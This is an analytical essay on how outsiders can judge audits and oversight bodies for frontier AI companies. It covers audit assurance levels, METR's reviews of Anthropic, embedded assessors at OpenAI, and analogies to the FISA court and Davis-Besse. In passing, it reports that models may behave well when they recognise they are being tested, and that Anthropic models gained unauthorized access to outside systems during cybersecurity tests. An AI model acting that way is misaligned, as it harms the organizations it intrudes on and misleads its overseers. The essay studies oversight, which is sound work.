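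The Nimrod supports their point about timing, since its safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. But they assume that safety cases work well in older industries, which researchers have barely tested. AI developers also cannot choose a model's abilities the way engineers choose the parts of an engine. Many abilities emerge during training, so developers will have to rely more on later tests. OpenAI's plan to require documentation before training continues would answer part of the objection, provided a training run can be stopped because of what the documents show.

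### What auditors can find with more access

A reviewer who sees only the safety case has to trust the test results in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an audit could have found. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
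| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to a model's workings, test logs, full safety cases, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
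| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for detecting paper safety, because a Level 1 auditor could read a flawless safety case without learning that staff had ignored it. At Level 2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. They also compare release checklists and decision records with what employees tell them.

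When the proposal appeared in January 2026, only Level 1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected Level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year but were unsure when the higher levels would be. Some of them work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from demand for deeper audits. But the limits they describe also apply to their employers' work.

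Readers can't judge an audit without knowing how it was done. In a 2025 paper, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", short disclosures of who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access they had, and how they protected the integrity of the work. A card makes it harder to hide that an audit was shallow, though it doesn't improve the audit itself.

Some checking could also happen inside the company. In 2023 Jonas Schuett argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function, a team that examines how the company manages risk and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it examines. Such a team could see far more of the company's daily work than a visiting auditor. But the company would still pay the team, as Boeing paid its delegates, so the team's findings would be most useful if outside auditors could read them.

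Someone also has to decide what a competent audit includes. In 2024 David Manheim and colleagues argued that fixed standards could do more harm than good, because AI changes quickly and inconsistent standards would multiply. They proposed a permanent audit standards board to keep the methods up to date. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. OpenAI has backed California bills on standards for AI auditors and on a system of independent safety assessments. A board run by the companies and their auditors might write standards as loose as the one for DNA software, so who sits on the board would matter at least as much as its power to revise the rules.

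### What METR's reviews changed at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the longest public record of reviewing one developer's safety arguments. That record began with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For that review, Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it planned to withhold from the public.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). METR worried that the model may have behaved well in some tests because it recognized them as tests, and it noted minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without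 a major incident.

The review therefore came too late to influence the release, but it did influence the report. METR reviewed the original version and a revised one that Anthropic sent on March 3, and expected the public version to change in the same way. In May, METR (2026) again published two reviews, of Anthropic's argument about models that automate AI research. One covered the report as it stood, and the other allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Even allowing for those changes, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

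The clearest change outside the documents happened almost by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the scan had missed. It contained another incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

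Anthropic found this incident itself, but it might not have done so without having to prepare for METR. The discovery also weakens part of the reasoning in METR's March review. It shows that a serious incident could go unnoticed for months, which makes a lack of known incidents less reassuring. The statement that weeks of public use had passed without a major incident could still be true, because this incident happened during a test.

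### A closer look, with most of the evidence removed

METR got much deeper access that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment from the company. In length and access, this resembled a Level 2 audit of one question: how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

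With this access, METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but sounded more certain than the private one, which people who read only the public report could not have known.

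In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was evidently willing to disagree with the company it was reviewing on an important point.

The public still could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for a company worried about the pace of AI development, but the removal means readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR did have the right to disclose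 that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a smaller METR review, was done on much weaker terms. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing and METR kept all its conclusions, but even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, and readers cannot see what the reviewer chose to leave out.

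### Assessors inside OpenAI

In October 2026 METR reported that outside testers with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps, and OpenAI said it had widened its coverage. Reading OpenAI's policies would probably not have revealed those gaps.

OpenAI has since invited in more outsiders. Staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its work from the inside (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 16). Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behavior such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

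In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say OpenAI's new safety program offers much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

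These restrictions cover some of the most useful kinds of evidence. At Boeing, such evidence included the internal minutes about MCAS and the delegates' doubts. An OpenAI employee with similar doubts may not want the company to know they spoke to an assessor. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but confidentiality agreements could protect many of them without the company having to approve each conversation.

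Apollo did negotiate the right to publish the conditions and limits of its work, which would give readers much of what an audit card is meant to provide. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo's own report can describe the access and resources it had, but to judge how much its findings influenced decisions, outsiders will also need to know what OpenAI did after receiving them.

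## How can an outsider tell whether an oversight body has real authority?

Outsiders seldom learn what a company did with a reviewer's findings. They usually hear only the verdict, which is nearly always a pass. The more likely the same body would be to pass something dangerous, the less a pass should reassure them.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 80% of the AI systems a review board examines are safe, and the board passes 98% of the safe ones. If it also passes 95% of the unsafe ones, then out of 1,000 systems it passes 784 safe ones and 190 unsafe ones. A system that passes has a 784 in 974 chance of being safe, or about 80.5%, up from 80% before the review. If a stricter board passes the same share of safe systems but only 30% of unsafe ones, it lets 60 unsafe systems through, and a system that passes has a 784 in 844 chance of being safe, or about 93%.

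A board can make its approval much more trustworthy only by catching more unsafe systems. If the strict board passed every safe system instead of 98% of them, a system it passed would still have about a 93% chance of being safe.

An outsider who doesn't know whether a board has real authority has to allow for both possibilities. If the two seem equally likely, a system that passes review has about an 86% chance of being safe. Planting faults in the systems under review would directly measure how many unsafe systems the board passes, but only someone with access can do that.

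### A court that almost never refuses

Outsiders can often find out an oversight board's refusal rate, but it is a poor guide to the board's authority because it depends on the quality of the submissions as well as on how strict the board is.

| | Lax board, 80% of systems safe | Strict board, 80% safe | Strict board, 99% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systems refused | 2.6% | 15.6% | 2.7% |
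| Chance that a system with a pass is safe | 80.5% | 92.9% | 99.7% |

The boards in the first and last columns refuse almost the same share of systems. A strict board may itself cause the pattern in the last column, since companies that expect a refusal will fix their systems first or not submit them.

Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decide in secret whether the government may wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists. The court rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years and got a reputation as a "rubber stamp", according to The Washington Times (2018).

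The Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress two counts of the court's decisions in 2025. The department counted 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, all of which the court approved, eight with changes. The courts' administrators counted from an earlier stage, when the government submits proposals at least a week before it wants a decision. Of 257 proposals for surveillance or searches, the court granted 157 as they stood, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The judges therefore changed or refused 39% of the proposals, but changed only about 3% of the final applications. When the government learns that a judge has doubts, it can rewrite or withdraw the proposal, so the weakest requests never become final applications.

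The 39% figure includes some small changes and misses others that may have mattered more. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles these counts, explained in its report for 2024 that a modification can mean a shorter period of surveillance or merely a new reporting requirement. The figure does not include cases in which the government added facts to its own application to satisfy a judge.

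Judges who change many applications may also still miss bad ones, because they normally hear only the government's side. In 2024 there were 352 applications, and the surveillance courts appointed outside advisers only seven times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications the court had approved to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The judges could have refused, but they relied on facts that the FBI had selected.

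### Signs of authority and how to fake them

Since passes and refusals tell an outsider so little about a body's authority, the outsider has to look at how the body works and what happens after it reaches a verdict. Eight signs can help, though a body without real authority can imitate any of them.

| Sign | How a powerless body could show it | What an outsider should ask |
|---|---|---|
| It can stop an activity without anyone's consent | The power exists on paper, but using it takes proof that nobody can get | What evidence would be enough? |
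| Its refusals or changes cost the company money | The company drops a plan it had already given up on and credits the body | What had the company planned before the verdict? |
| It sees raw evidence and talks to staff | The company picks the files and the people | Who chose the sample? |
| It controls its budget, appointments and dismissals | It has its own budget, but the people it checks choose its members | Who can end a member's term? |
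| Anyone who overrules it records the reasons | The reasons are a stock phrase | Do they answer the body's argument? |
| Its findings concern hazards | It describes gaps in documents as safety findings | Would fixing the problem make anyone safer? |
| Little time passes between a finding and a fix | Managers close findings by issuing a new document | How old are the findings that remain open? |
| Its members publish their dissent | They dissent only on minor matters | Has anyone dissented on a decision the company cared about? |

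It is especially easy for a company to make its repair times look good. Suppose an auditor reports ten hazards, and the company fixes eight of them in ten days each but has left the two most expensive unrepaired for three years. The company can truthfully report an average repair time of ten days, because the average counts only finished repairs.

Legal protection against dismissal can fail. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 federal inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

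A sign of real authority is most informative when powerless bodies rarely show it. As an example with invented percentages, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a body has real authority, and then learns one more fact about it.

| What the outsider learns | Share of bodies with authority | Share of bodies without it | New chance that the body has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its charter calls it independent | 90% | 80% | 53% |
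| It has publicly imposed a costly refusal | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| It has never done so | 60% | 95% | 39% |

An oversight body shows strong evidence of authority when it refuses something and the refusal imposes a significant loss on the organization it oversees. In January 2024, for example, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX, and Boeing could not exceed the cap without the agency's consent. The absence of such a refusal is only moderate evidence against authority, because a body with real power may not have needed to use it yet.

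### The shutdown order that never went out

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, can order a plant to shut down without the owner's consent. In late 2001 its staff drafted such an order for Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but then let the plant keep running.

Earlier that year, workers at a plant in South Carolina had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the owners of similar plants to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling stop at the end of March.

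According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC had good reason to suspect a leak, which its rules prohibited. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks. FirstEnergy had not recently looked at all of its tubes, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely.

The NRC nevertheless decided that it needed more direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown. GAO called this a "Catch-22", because only an inspection could provide the proof and only a shutdown would allow an inspection. The staff then drafted a shutdown order on the grounds that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. But the NRC never issued it and instead agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown by February 16, 2002, about halfway between the two dates.

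On March 7, FirstEnergy discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water at that spot, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. In a preliminary analysis, the NRC estimated that the damage had raised the chance of harm to the reactor core by six in a thousand, six times its threshold for a "significant" event. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

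People still disagreed about why the NRC had held back. Its inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The inspector general also observed that considering the cost fitted one of the agency's own goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners, and the NRC (2003) repeated this finding in its response. In Ideastream's broadcast *Regulating the NRC* (2002), David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that senior regulators had overridden their engineers' safety concerns, which an NRC official denied.

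The written record did not settle the argument. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account, quotes the staff's judgment that "sufficient information" justified running the plant until February 16. The NRC gave no fuller explanation for more than a year, and GAO found that explanation incomplete. The agency had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance on changes to operating licenses. GAO concluded that it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable. It also said that, even by the NRC's own estimate, the risk exceeded what the NRC generally accepts. The NRC (2004) called this claim "not factually correct".

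FirstEnergy deserves much of the blame. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant. Like the surveillance court, the NRC relied on facts from the party that wanted its approval.

The burden of proof mattered as much as the legal power. If FirstEnergy had been required to prove that its tubes were sound, it would have needed the same inspection, and so would have had to shut down by the end of December. An outsider should therefore ask both whether a body can stop something and what happens when the evidence is missing. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

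### Who could stop an AI company?

Most bodies that oversee frontier AI developers have short track records, and much of their work is confidential. An outsider therefore has to rely heavily on the bodies' written powers, even though Davis-Besse shows how little those can guarantee.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closely involved in decisions about new models but has no power to block them. It reviews test results, can ask for deeper tests or outside opinions, and advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. Under rules OpenAI published in April 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The rules state that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms.

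In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group. A smaller step would be to disclose how often they use that power. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases and lets employees request a summary of the group's advice, but it does not promise to tell the public when its leaders go against that advice. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't show that the group has authority either, because the leaders may have wanted to pause anyway.

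The group also depends on other OpenAI staff for its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Nobody disputes that senior staff in separate areas now share the work, but outsiders cannot tell whether the group gets better or worse reports as a result. The group's rules may change too, since OpenAI is revising the framework that contains them (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

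The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more power. Under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the committee, told the Associated Press soon afterward that it could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes. The agreement may not be permanent. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

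Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). That share earns no money and does not expire. Under the structure in Anthropic's October filing to go public, the seven founders jointly hold another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

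According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the trustees serve one-year terms, like the members of OpenAI's advisory group, but elect their own successors. Anthropic's managers therefore cannot get rid of a critical trustee by declining to reappoint them.

The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. In early October, one of its four seats on the seven-member board was empty. The remaining directors were split evenly between those who owed their seats to the trust and those who did not, and loops notes that the chief executive breaks ties. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat, but it would still have no direct say over the release of a particular model. The trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model could be released before they managed either.

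The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot read what information the trustees may demand or how others could abolish the trust. In June, Fortune described a paper noting that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust. If that rule still applies after the sale of shares and counts every vote, nobody could end the trust without the founders' votes. This would protect the trust from outside investors but leave it less protected against the founders, who are among the people it is supposed to hold in check.

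The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has the strongest legal powers of these bodies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are enforceable from August 2026. The Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act, so a lack of fines in the first few months would be weak evidence about whether it will use its powers under the AI Act.

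The AI Office is independent of the companies but not of the Commission, which could weigh a safety order against other interests, such as trade with the United States. The Office may also have a limited view of unreleased models. OpenAI's framework for complying with European and Californian law sometimes covers models used only inside the company, but only for the risk that they get around oversight.

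Technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute have tested several companies' models before release, but no law obliges developers to give them access, and the institute cannot block a release. The government funds the institute, so companies cannot cut its budget. But they can stop giving it access, so it has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

A body without legal power can still get things fixed. In 2025, testers from the institute's American counterpart found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That speed is a good sign, but the flaws were presumably easy to fix, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want them gone. It would be stronger evidence of authority if a company delayed a profitable model for months because government testers had asked it to.

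| Body | Can it stop a release without the company's consent? | Who chooses its members or staff? | What evidence can it get? | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | OpenAI's leadership | Internal test reports, and deeper tests on request | How often leadership rejects its advice |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Yes, under the 2025 agreement | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Reports that it requires from leadership | Whether it has ever halted or changed a release |
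| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, but it elects most of the directors | The trustees themselves | Unknown | The trust agreement, including how others could end the trust |
| EU AI Office | Yes, through the Commission | The Commission | Documents and access to models, by law | Changes that companies make after informal talks |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | The British government | What developers agree to share | Unpublished findings, and what developers held back |

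OpenAI could fill the gap in the first row by publishing counts like the surveillance court's: how many proposed releases the advisory group approved as submitted, how many it wanted to change, and how many went ahead against its advice. With only a few major releases a year, the figures would be rough, but they would reveal very little about any model. The court publishes its counts every year even though it deals with secret wiretaps, so confidentiality alone is a weak reason for an AI company to withhold similar counts.
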